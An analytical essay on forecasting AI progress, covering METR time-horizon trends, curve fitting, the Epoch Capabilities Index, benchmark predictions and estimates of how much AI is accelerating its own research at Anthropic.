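Some forecasters expect the fast growth since 2024 to be temporary. Much of it probably came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning began as a small share of the computing power that companies use for training. Increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9% if it starts at 1% of the total, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if it starts at half. Once reinforcement learning is a large share, it can grow only about as fast as computing power overall, and progress may fall back to its earlier rate.

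Progress in 2025 partly supports this view. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that scaling up reinforcement learning could bring an 8-hour horizon by August of that year. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. ryan_greenblatt read the data as showing progress around 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. Reinforcement learning had helped, but each gain had taken a lot of computing power.

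If the doubling time had returned from 4 months to 7 in June 2026, the horizon would have been about 28 hours in November. The reported figure was about 40 hours, but it is uncertain enough that a mid-year slowdown remains possible. METR (2026) judged in September that Claude Mythos 5.2 was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of information from Anthropic and the model's performance on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. This is evidence that capabilities were still improving, but it doesn't show how quickly.

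Data from inside the companies are mixed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time in the company's own research grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. But the agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% to 46% in seven months. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, that rise corresponds to about 1.9 doublings of the horizon, or one every 3.8 months. The two results may differ because tasks were chosen better, because most of the growth came before June, or because agents improved more at long tasks than at doing short ones reliably.

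The argument about computing power is sound, but it doesn't show when a slowdown would start. Someone who used it to predict a slowdown in early 2026 would have been wrong, but one may still come in 2027.

### Has the curve already turned?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani make the stronger claim that METR's data support plateauing growth about as well as exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises ever faster until a turning point and then levels off. In their fit, the turning point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

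A sigmoid of this kind is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is June 2025. The record horizon then was between o3's 1 hour 34 minutes and GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling should be roughly 3 to 4.5 hours. The simple sigmoid was wrong within months. The last model in the paper's data was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025. Opus 4.5 came out later that month and measured 4 hours 49 minutes. Opus 4.6 measured about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

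The sigmoid had looked good because of how Ge and colleagues scored the fit. They squared each curve's errors in minutes, which gives a typical miss of about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for METR's exponential. The few most recent models determine nearly all of that score, since a 10% error on GPT-5 is 14 minutes while a 100% error on GPT-2 is a few seconds. METR fitted its line by minimising errors in the logarithm, so a 10% error counts the same for every model. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues tested it on the same data they fitted it to. They acknowledge that the two curves aren't directly comparable.

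Their more elaborate model, which is harder to dismiss, treats the horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning that companies began to train into models in 2024, each following its own sigmoid. The fitted turning points are 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several such curves, with turning points spread out in time, grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as one component after another levels off, and stops growing after the last one does. On this view, the long exponential trend came from a series of separate breakthroughs and will end if new ones stop arriving.

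This model implies slower growth from the second half of 2026. The 3.6-month doubling time doesn't refute it, because that figure comes from a line fitted to many months of releases, and a change since June would barely affect it. But anyone who planned for a plateau in the first half of the year would have been wrong. Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible.

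METR's reply to sigmoid fits in general is that the left side of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings. Our example shows how badly this can go. Take three curves that start at 5 hours and initially double about every 4 months, one with a ceiling of 100 hours, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and one with none:

| Ceiling | After 3 months | After 13 months | After 25 months |
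|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 8.1 hours | 33 hours | 80 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 8.4 hours | 46 hours | 277 hours |
| None | 8.4 hours | 48 hours | 381 hours |

After three months the curves differ by less than 4%, and METR's confidence intervals are far wider than that. Forecasters therefore can't tell from the data whether a ceiling exists, even if an exponential fits well. They need some other reason to expect one, such as a shortage of computing power.

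### Combining the lines

A forecaster who can't decide between the lines can give each a weight and add them up. The probability that the horizon exceeds some length x is

P(h > x) = w₁P₁(h > x) + w₂P₂(h > x) + …

where each w is the weight on one line, the weights sum to 1, and each P is the probability under that line. Every line also needs a margin for scatter. Here, suppose the measured horizon falls within a factor of 1.4 of the line about two-thirds of the time.

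The weights in the third column are a matter of judgement. They only illustrate what a forecaster might have chosen in January 2026.

| Line, from 5 hours in November 2025 | End of 2026 | Weight in January | Weight after November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau at the current level | 5 hours | 10% | under 1% |
| 7-month doubling | 18 hours | 30% | 19% |
| 4-month doubling, slowing to 7 in June | 30 hours | 20% | 25% |
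| 4-month doubling | 48 hours | 30% | 43% |
| Accelerating, each doubling 10% shorter | 66 hours | 10% | 13% |

With the January weights, the combined forecast has a median of 30 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 53. It gives about a 35% chance of passing 40 hours, compared with Cotra's 20%. Using only the 7-month line, with the same scatter, would have given a range of just 14 to 24 hours, because it leaves out the possibility that the line is wrong.

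Bayes' rule updates the weights when a new result comes in. It multiplies each line's weight by the probability of the new result under that line, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. For November 2026 the five lines predicted 5, 16, 28, 40 and 52 hours. The last column shows the weights after a reading of 40 hours, assuming such a reading is within a factor of two of the truth about two-thirds of the time. The plateau is nearly eliminated. The 7-month line loses about a third of its weight, but a reading this noisy can't rule it out.

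The weights in the last column can also produce a forecast for the end of 2027. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, a 7-month doubling time gives about 145 hours, a 4-month doubling time gives about 380, and the accelerating curve gives about 2,400, which is more than a working year. With these weights and a factor of two for scatter, the median forecast is about 275 hours, or seven working weeks. The 20th percentile is about 120 hours and the 80th is about 750.

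That range still doesn't account for the possibility that the curve levels off at a higher value. November's measurement ruled out a plateau at 5 hours but not one at 100 hours, and giving some weight to a 100-hour plateau would mainly lower the bottom of the forecast range.

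## Predicting test scores from computing power, release dates and combined indexes

METR measures the time horizon on one set of tasks, and only for some models. A planner may care more about another benchmark, such as a test of hacking skill. Forecasters try to predict scores on such benchmarks from facts that are easier to know in advance, mainly a model's release date and the computing power used to train it.

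### One step or two

The one-step method fits a curve that runs directly from the input to the score:

y = σ(ax + b)

Here y is the score, from 0 to 1, and x is the input, such as the release date. a and b are the values that best fit past results, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the S-shaped logistic curve that METR also uses. It keeps every prediction between 0 and 1.

Only models that have taken the test provide data for fitting this curve. If eight models have taken it and the best scored 30%, the data cover the bottom of the S but reveal very little about how steeply it rises.

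The two-step method puts a measure of general ability, z, between the input and the score:

z = cx + d

y = σ(ez + f)

The line from x to z shows how the ability of the best models grows. Any leading model whose general ability is known can help to fit it, even if that model never took the test. The curve from z to y shows how ability turns into a score on the test, and old or weak models can help to fit it as long as they took the test. The method can also forecast a new model's score before anyone has tested it.

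These methods work only if models that do well on most tests also do well on the test being predicted, which they usually do. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which a single number per model accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores.

### A trial of six methods

Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods of predicting a model's test score. Each method starts from either the model's release date or its training compute, and predicts the score directly, by first estimating an Elo rating, or by first estimating a number called PC-1.

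An Elo rating comes from contests between pairs. On the website Chatbot Arena, people see answers from two models and pick the one they prefer, and the winning model gains points. PC-1, the first principal component, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models.

Companies often train a small model on more data than would be ideal, because small models are cheaper to run. To adjust for this, Pimpale and colleagues replaced each model's training compute with the smallest amount that should have produced an equally good model.

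They then backtested the methods, which means trying them on past data using only what was known at the time. They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The scores came from six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models, in percentage points.

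| Route to the score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Predicting scores from release date through PC-1 worked best, and predicting them through Elo came second. Pimpale and colleagues still used Elo for their forecasts because nearly every leading model has a public Elo rating, while many lack the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires. They dropped training compute because most leading companies no longer disclose it.

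Among the strongest models, a later release date usually means both more compute and better training methods. The pattern is weaker across all models, because companies release small, cheap models alongside their strongest ones. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all 38 models, not just the best, release date was the worst of the four measures, with a typical error of 14.6 points against 6.8 for PC-1.

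The backtest provides little evidence about how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be, because some of its test periods lasted only two months and each included few frontier models.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues applied the Elo method to three agent benchmarks. SWE-Bench Verified tests agents on real bugs in public software projects, Cybench tests them on hacking challenges, and RE-Bench tests them on research engineering tasks in machine learning. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a human expert.

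Separate forecasts cover weak and strong elicitation. The weak version used results from 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python tool, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The strong version added the best public results, which often came from scaffolds tuned to the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62% in the best public one, a gap three times the typical error in the backtest.

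| Benchmark | January 2026, weak elicitation | January 2026, strong elicitation | Date of reaching 90% with strong elicitation | 95% interval for that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | December 2026 (score of 1, weak elicitation) | August 2025 to May 2033 |

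The strong forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was good. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast of 87% was around six points too high for the start of the year, which is less than the typical backtest error. Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling* gives 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May. The best agents therefore passed 90% close to the forecast date of March. By June, Claude Mythos 5 had reached 95.5%, according to *Benchmark Update* (2026), though OpenAI had already said the benchmark was no longer useful.

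Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for models that use more computing power to reason before answering. On this benchmark, the warning proved unnecessary. The 54% forecast is harder to judge, because a fair comparison would require testing the models of January 2026 in the same simple scaffold.

Cybench scores also depend heavily on the scaffold and the number of attempts, but other evidence suggests that a forecast from early 2025 would have underestimated agents' hacking ability in spring 2026. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The forecast interval for matching a human expert on RE-Bench spans nearly eight years. It probably contains the right date, but it is too wide to be of much use to a ministry for planning.

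Elo ratings may be less useful for the next forecast of this kind. In June 2026 the top eight models in Chatbot Arena spanned only about 55 points, the narrowest spread on record according to *Benchmark Update*. A model with a 55-point lead over another beats it about 58% of the time. When people can barely choose between two models' answers, their votes don't show which model would make the better agent. An Elo rating also measures a model only against the others in the pool, which keeps changing.

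### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI estimates models' general ability from benchmark results instead of votes. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper behind the method, but Epoch owns the index and runs it independently.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

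score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

- C_m is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.

The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

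Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for values that would make the observed scores likely. Suppose models A and B took one benchmark, B and C took another, and A and C have no test in common. The first benchmark helps to place A relative to B, and the second helps to place B relative to C, so the index can compare A with C. With enough such overlaps, it can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, even though the old tests are too easy for the new model and the new tests are too hard for the old one.

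The zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Since November 2026 it has used a Bayesian version of the calculation, which gives a range of plausible values for every other model. The index has no built-in ceiling, but a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, so rating the best models requires a steady supply of benchmarks they haven't yet saturated.

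A single number also doesn't show where a model is strongest. In Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower overall, at 164, but higher on software engineering, at 167, so the software score is the better basis for forecasting coding agents.

### The speed-up of 2024 and the index since

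Epoch AI first reported that the best ECI score had risen by about 8 points per year before April 2024 and about 15 per year afterwards. The early part of that trend is unreliable because it includes estimates for models from before 2023, when data were sparse.

A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data from September 2026, excludes those models and divides the rest by type. Records set by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024. Records set by other models rose by 6 points a year.

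Epoch's trend line reaches about 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. With these values, the formula predicts that the best new model will score about 88% on WeirdML, with a range of 84% to 92%, and about 99% on ARC-AGI. If the index rises 14 points a year, the best models cross the useful range of ARC-AGI, from 20% to 80%, in about eleven months. They take two and a half years to cross WeirdML's useful range, which makes WeirdML much more useful for forecasts a year ahead.

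A straight line through the nine record-setting reasoning models up to December 2025 rises by 13 points a year. It predicts 160.7 for 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 came out and scored 162.5, a score the line reaches about seven weeks later. For mid-October it predicts 165. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Gemini 4 Argon at 166 that month, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra sharing the top spot. Both predictions were close, but they rely on scores that Epoch re-estimated in 2026, which a forecaster in December 2025 would not have had. The older 6-point trend would have predicted only about 144 for June.

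The records also bear on whether progress slowed in mid-2026. No model beat Fable 5 over the summer, and by the end of August the record was about two months behind the trend. The autumn releases made up most of the gap. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Converting the index into a time horizon

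People often use other benchmarks to estimate time horizons that METR hasn't measured. Epoch AI noted that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, if the index rises 14 points a year, the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, the same as METR's figure for models released since 2023.

The rule is less exact for individual models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both have an ECI of 150, but METR measured their horizons at 3 hours 34 minutes and 5 hours 20 minutes. Adding 16 points, to reach the October 2026 ECI of 166, gives a horizon of 33 hours if we start from GPT-5 and 49 hours if we start from Opus 4.5. The best public models in November had a reported horizon of about 40 hours, halfway between the two.

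One forecaster tried a more careful conversion in February 2026, before METR had published horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The forecaster added four recent benchmarks to Epoch's data, re-estimated every model's capability, and fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, using eight models that METR had measured. The estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex was close to the 8.7 hours that followers on Twitter had guessed. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was far above their guess of 7.9 hours, mainly because the model scored very high on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest of the benchmarks by the forecaster's calculation.

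Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also did extremely well on ARC-AGI-2. When the forecaster added its scores, the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 fell and that of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, rose. Opus 4.6 fell slightly below GPT-5.3-Codex, although neither model had taken a new test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead at 11 hours.

The forecaster had suspected that companies publish the scores that make their models look good, and so had distrusted the high first estimate for Opus 4.6 and guessed 8.7 hours instead. METR's corrected measurement was about 12 hours. Gemini also lost its lead, and its ECI is slightly lower than the other two models' in Epoch's September 2026 data, which includes many more results for each model.

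A new model's first ECI may therefore change by several points once independent testers have run the model on more benchmarks, and a 5-point increase can double the estimated horizon. Scores in Epoch's own index also shift, but by less. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 has had scores of both 164 and 166.

### Computing power as an early sign

Companies have to buy chips before they can train models or run agents on them, so chip sales give some advance notice. Epoch estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

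These figures help to predict how large the next training runs could be, but they are a weak guide to what the resulting models can do. Outsiders don't know how a company divides its chips between training, experiments and customers. Even when given each model's training compute, the best compute-based method in the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues missed by about 10 points. The growth of chip sales slowed after 2023, just as the ECI began to rise faster, so a forecast based on chip sales alone would have predicted slower progress. Much of the gain came from reasoning models, which depended on a new way of using computing power as well as more of it.

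Data from single quarters is even noisier. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by only about 65%. The newer chips are more powerful, so counting chips underestimates the growth in computing power.

Capacity to run agents has grown faster than chip sales. Epoch estimates that it grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, doubling every five and a half months. Epoch expects this growth to slow. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they all ran on cheap models.

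Computing capacity limits how much people can use agents. A labour ministry can use figures on capacity to judge whether a chip shortage is likely to hold back adoption, but not whether the agents will be good enough to adopt. The limit also depends on how much computing power each task takes. If agents came to use ten times as much per task, a 4.6-fold rise in capacity would support fewer than half as many tasks as before.

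### Whether a point always means the same amount

Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. On that view, a steeper rise in scores over time means faster progress. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units in this sense, so claims about acceleration may have no fixed meaning.

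Test scores don't have equal units the way temperature does. One degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale, but getting six out of ten on a maths test doesn't make someone 50% better at maths than a person who got four. The size of each step in the ECI depends on the logistic curve that Epoch chose. Lewis points out that a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fits the benchmark data about equally well and would space the models somewhat differently.

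Lewis considers that a minor problem and worries more that the benchmarks changed along with the models. Around 2024, researchers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are strengths of reasoning models. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. If the tests shifted towards the new models' strengths, the index could show a speed-up even if general ability had grown steadily.

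METR's chart may have a similar fault. About a quarter of its tasks are single software actions that take a person seconds, and most of the rest are longer projects. Scores began to climb faster at about the point where the models ran out of short tasks. If the chart does have this fault, both speed-ups would come from the same measurement error, and neither would confirm the other.

Measuring ability in hours also leads to odd results. Lewis points out that the horizon of Opus 4.6 is more than twice that of Opus 4.5. That increase looks ordinary on a logarithmic scale, but if ability were proportional to the horizon, AI would have progressed more in the ten weeks between those two releases than in its whole previous history.

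Lewis calls the evidence for a measurement error "far from conclusive". The newer benchmarks may separate models better, in which case the calculation accounts for their steeper slopes and the acceleration is real. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but that would also happen if reasoning models had sped up progress only in some fields.

Many forecasts don't need an index with equal units. If Epoch stretched its scale so that every point above 150 counted as two, progress since GPT-5 would appear twice as fast, but the models would stay in the same order, and the date an agent first scored 90% on a given test wouldn't change. Estimates of how many months one model trails another would also be the same on any scale that keeps the models in order. For example, Mantell and Stewart report that on cybersecurity, the best model with freely downloadable weights matches the top closed models from six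 to seven months earlier.

A forecast made by extending a line depends on the scale, because a trend that is straight on one scale curves on another. But a forecaster can check whether a trend has held without deciding what a point on the scale means, and the ECI line from December 2025 held up well for ten months. Lewis's objection counts against a forecast that "AI progress will double in speed next year" unless the forecaster says on which measure, but it has much less force against a forecast that names a test, a score and a date.

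## Models in which AI speeds up its own development

Extending a trend works only while the causes of past growth stay the same, and one of them, the way AI research is done, may be changing. AI companies now use agents to write code, run experiments and analyse results, so a better agent can help them build the next one sooner. Some economic models predict that this could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*.

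Forecasters can't yet tell from time horizons whether AI is speeding up its own development. To find out, they need a model of how agents affect research and evidence from inside AI companies.

### The loop and an equation for it

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback into stages. With training as a separate step, they are:

1. A better model lets agents take over more research work.
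2. Researchers get more done each week.
3. Given enough chips for experiments, they find better methods sooner.
4. The next training run uses those methods and produces a better model.

A minimal equation for the rate of progress is

v = (1 − w) + w · U^0.55 · k^0.45, where U = 1 / (1 − f)

- v is the rate of progress, as a multiple of the rate before AI helped.
- w is the share of the earlier progress that came from better methods. The rest came from larger training runs, which agents don't speed up here.
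- U is the uplift, or how many times faster researchers would have to work at everything they do to achieve as much without AI.
- f is the share of the research work that agents have taken over, assuming that people spend the time saved on the rest.
- k is the computing power available for experiments, as a multiple of its earlier trend.

The exponents are Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimates, which Kwa (2026) uses to convert uplift into research speed. Cotra reckons that for overall progress to double, better methods would have to arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which puts w between a half and two-thirds. With w at 0.6 and k at 1, the equation gives:

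| Share of research work done by agents | Uplift | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| 50% | 2x | 1.3x |
| 75% | 4x | 1.7x |
| 90% | 10x | 2.5x |
| 99% | 100x | 8x |

Automating the first half of the work raises the rate of progress by less than a third, while increasing the automated share from 90% to 99% triples it.

In a model with a full feedback loop, the uplift grows as the agents improve. Suppose agents start out doing half the work, and U − 1 doubles with every six months' worth of progress at the old rate. The first six months' worth then takes 4.4 months, the second 3.6 and the third 2.9. After a year the company has made 21 months of progress, compared with 15 if the agents had kept doing half the work. At the old seven-month doubling time, the extra six months of progress amount to a little less than one doubling of the time horizon.

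If the agents start by doing 75% of the work, the same equation goes to infinity in just under a year. This is partly because it leaves out an effect that Cotra describes, in which ideas get harder to find and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. In this example, each six months' worth of progress multiplies research output by at most 1.46. If the next discoveries become harder by more than that factor, after allowing for growth in staff and chips, the acceleration fades. Nobody has measured the increase in difficulty well enough to know whether this would happen.

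### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up its own development comes from one company, Anthropic. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to try the models.

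METR published its conclusions on 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised them.

The public part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that growth was 1.9 times its earlier rate, but the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or Anthropic may tune its models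 to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Part of the rise may also have been a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped with Claude Mythos and otherwise grew at the old rate. The unreleased models rule that out. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.6 to 1.7 times the old rate also fit the data well. A forecaster who accepts that version should extend only the growth rate after the jump, because the jump won't recur.

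METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration AI caused.

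Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

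The published evidence therefore supports an acceleration of uncertain size, and the narrower claim of about 2 depends on trusting METR. Two reasons to trust it are that METR kept control of its conclusions and that, as Mowshowitz notes, its team had not expected substantial acceleration. But METR depends on companies for access, and one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

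The public also got the news late. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa writes that the private version had a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

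### From a speed-up to a date

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the full loop. AI first automates coding, then research taste (the skill of choosing experiments worth running), and progress then accelerates towards superintelligence. The December 2025 version predicted that coding would be fully automated three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group expected less help from AI before that point.

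In April 2026, AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the coding milestone had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

In August the group added a simpler method that extrapolates the uplift in coding, U. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assumes that U − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time of U − 1 at 5 months and the uplift at full automation at 20. U − 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall median, after weighing all the methods, was November 2027. Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

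METR's report implied a larger speed-up than these forecasts had considered likely. In their update of 10 November, Lifland and colleagues converted METR's two judgements, a doubling and an 80% share for AI, into a 1.7-fold speed-up attributable to AI. By that measure, progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's own fast scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts, had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance.

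Their main target is now a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the best human researchers with no AI. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of this before 2029. After the report, all the forecasters thought it likely to arrive in 2027 unless companies slowed down deliberately. They reached dates by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
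|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| Full model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

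The two dates for research taste depend on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the parameters. The dates for ECI depend on when they assume the speed-up began. Davidson's date assumes that better software alone can keep the loop accelerating.

The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so if that speed-up is large, their dates are too late. The agreement between methods is also weaker support than it looks, because most of them start from data about Anthropic, and two use the company's own accounts of how much AI helps. If Anthropic's progress in 2026 was unusual, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason.

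### Filtering simulated histories

The February date comes from running the full model many times. Each run draws its parameters, such as how much experiments depend on computing power, from the forecasters' stated ranges and produces a simulated history of AI progress. The forecasters then apply Bayes' rule by discarding every history in which AI's contribution in November 2026 is far from 1.7 and taking the dates from the rest.

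Filtering on November alone selects histories in which AI is already a good researcher. In the median history, AI's research taste matches the median human researcher's by September 2026, and further automation leads to the milestone within months.

Lifland and colleagues then added a second condition, that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. The predicted date moved later. Most histories that reach 1.7 in November were below 1.2 in May and climbed steeply in between, so adding the second condition gives more weight to histories with slower growth.

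A higher starting point in May implies slower growth since then, and so a lower projected rate of progress. In a history where progress was running at 1.1 times the old rate in May, the part above 1 grew sevenfold in six months, from 0.1 to 0.7. If that growth continued, progress would be running at 5.9 times the old rate by May 2027. In a history that started at 1.2, the part above 1 grew only 3.5-fold, from 0.2 to 0.7, and progress would reach only about 3.5 times the old rate by the same date.

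If under 4% of the histories survive filtering, the forecast rests on the model's extremes, where its assumptions have been checked least. Filtering can find the parameters that best fit a surprise, but it can't show that the equations were wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations of their model's failure and reached no strong conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of their update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%.

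### If the true figure is 1.3

If the overall rate is 1.3 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI is 1.24. In the equation above, a speed-up of 1.24 requires an uplift (U) of about 1.8, while a speed-up of 1.7 requires an uplift of 4. If U − 1 doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumed for coding, U would take about nine months to grow from 1.8 to 4. That delay is enough to push a forecast of late 2027 into the second half of 2028. The lower speed-up would also remove most of the surprise, since Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz.

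Other evidence suggests a figure between the two. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but Kwa used it to estimate the uplift. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.8. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 because AI may write longer code for the same job and because people now produce code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. In the equation, an uplift of 2.5 gives a rate of 1.4 for mid-2026.

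Staff estimates are much higher. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model sped them up about 12-fold on average. METR gave the polls little weight, and its early-2025 experiment with open-source developers supports that caution. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%.

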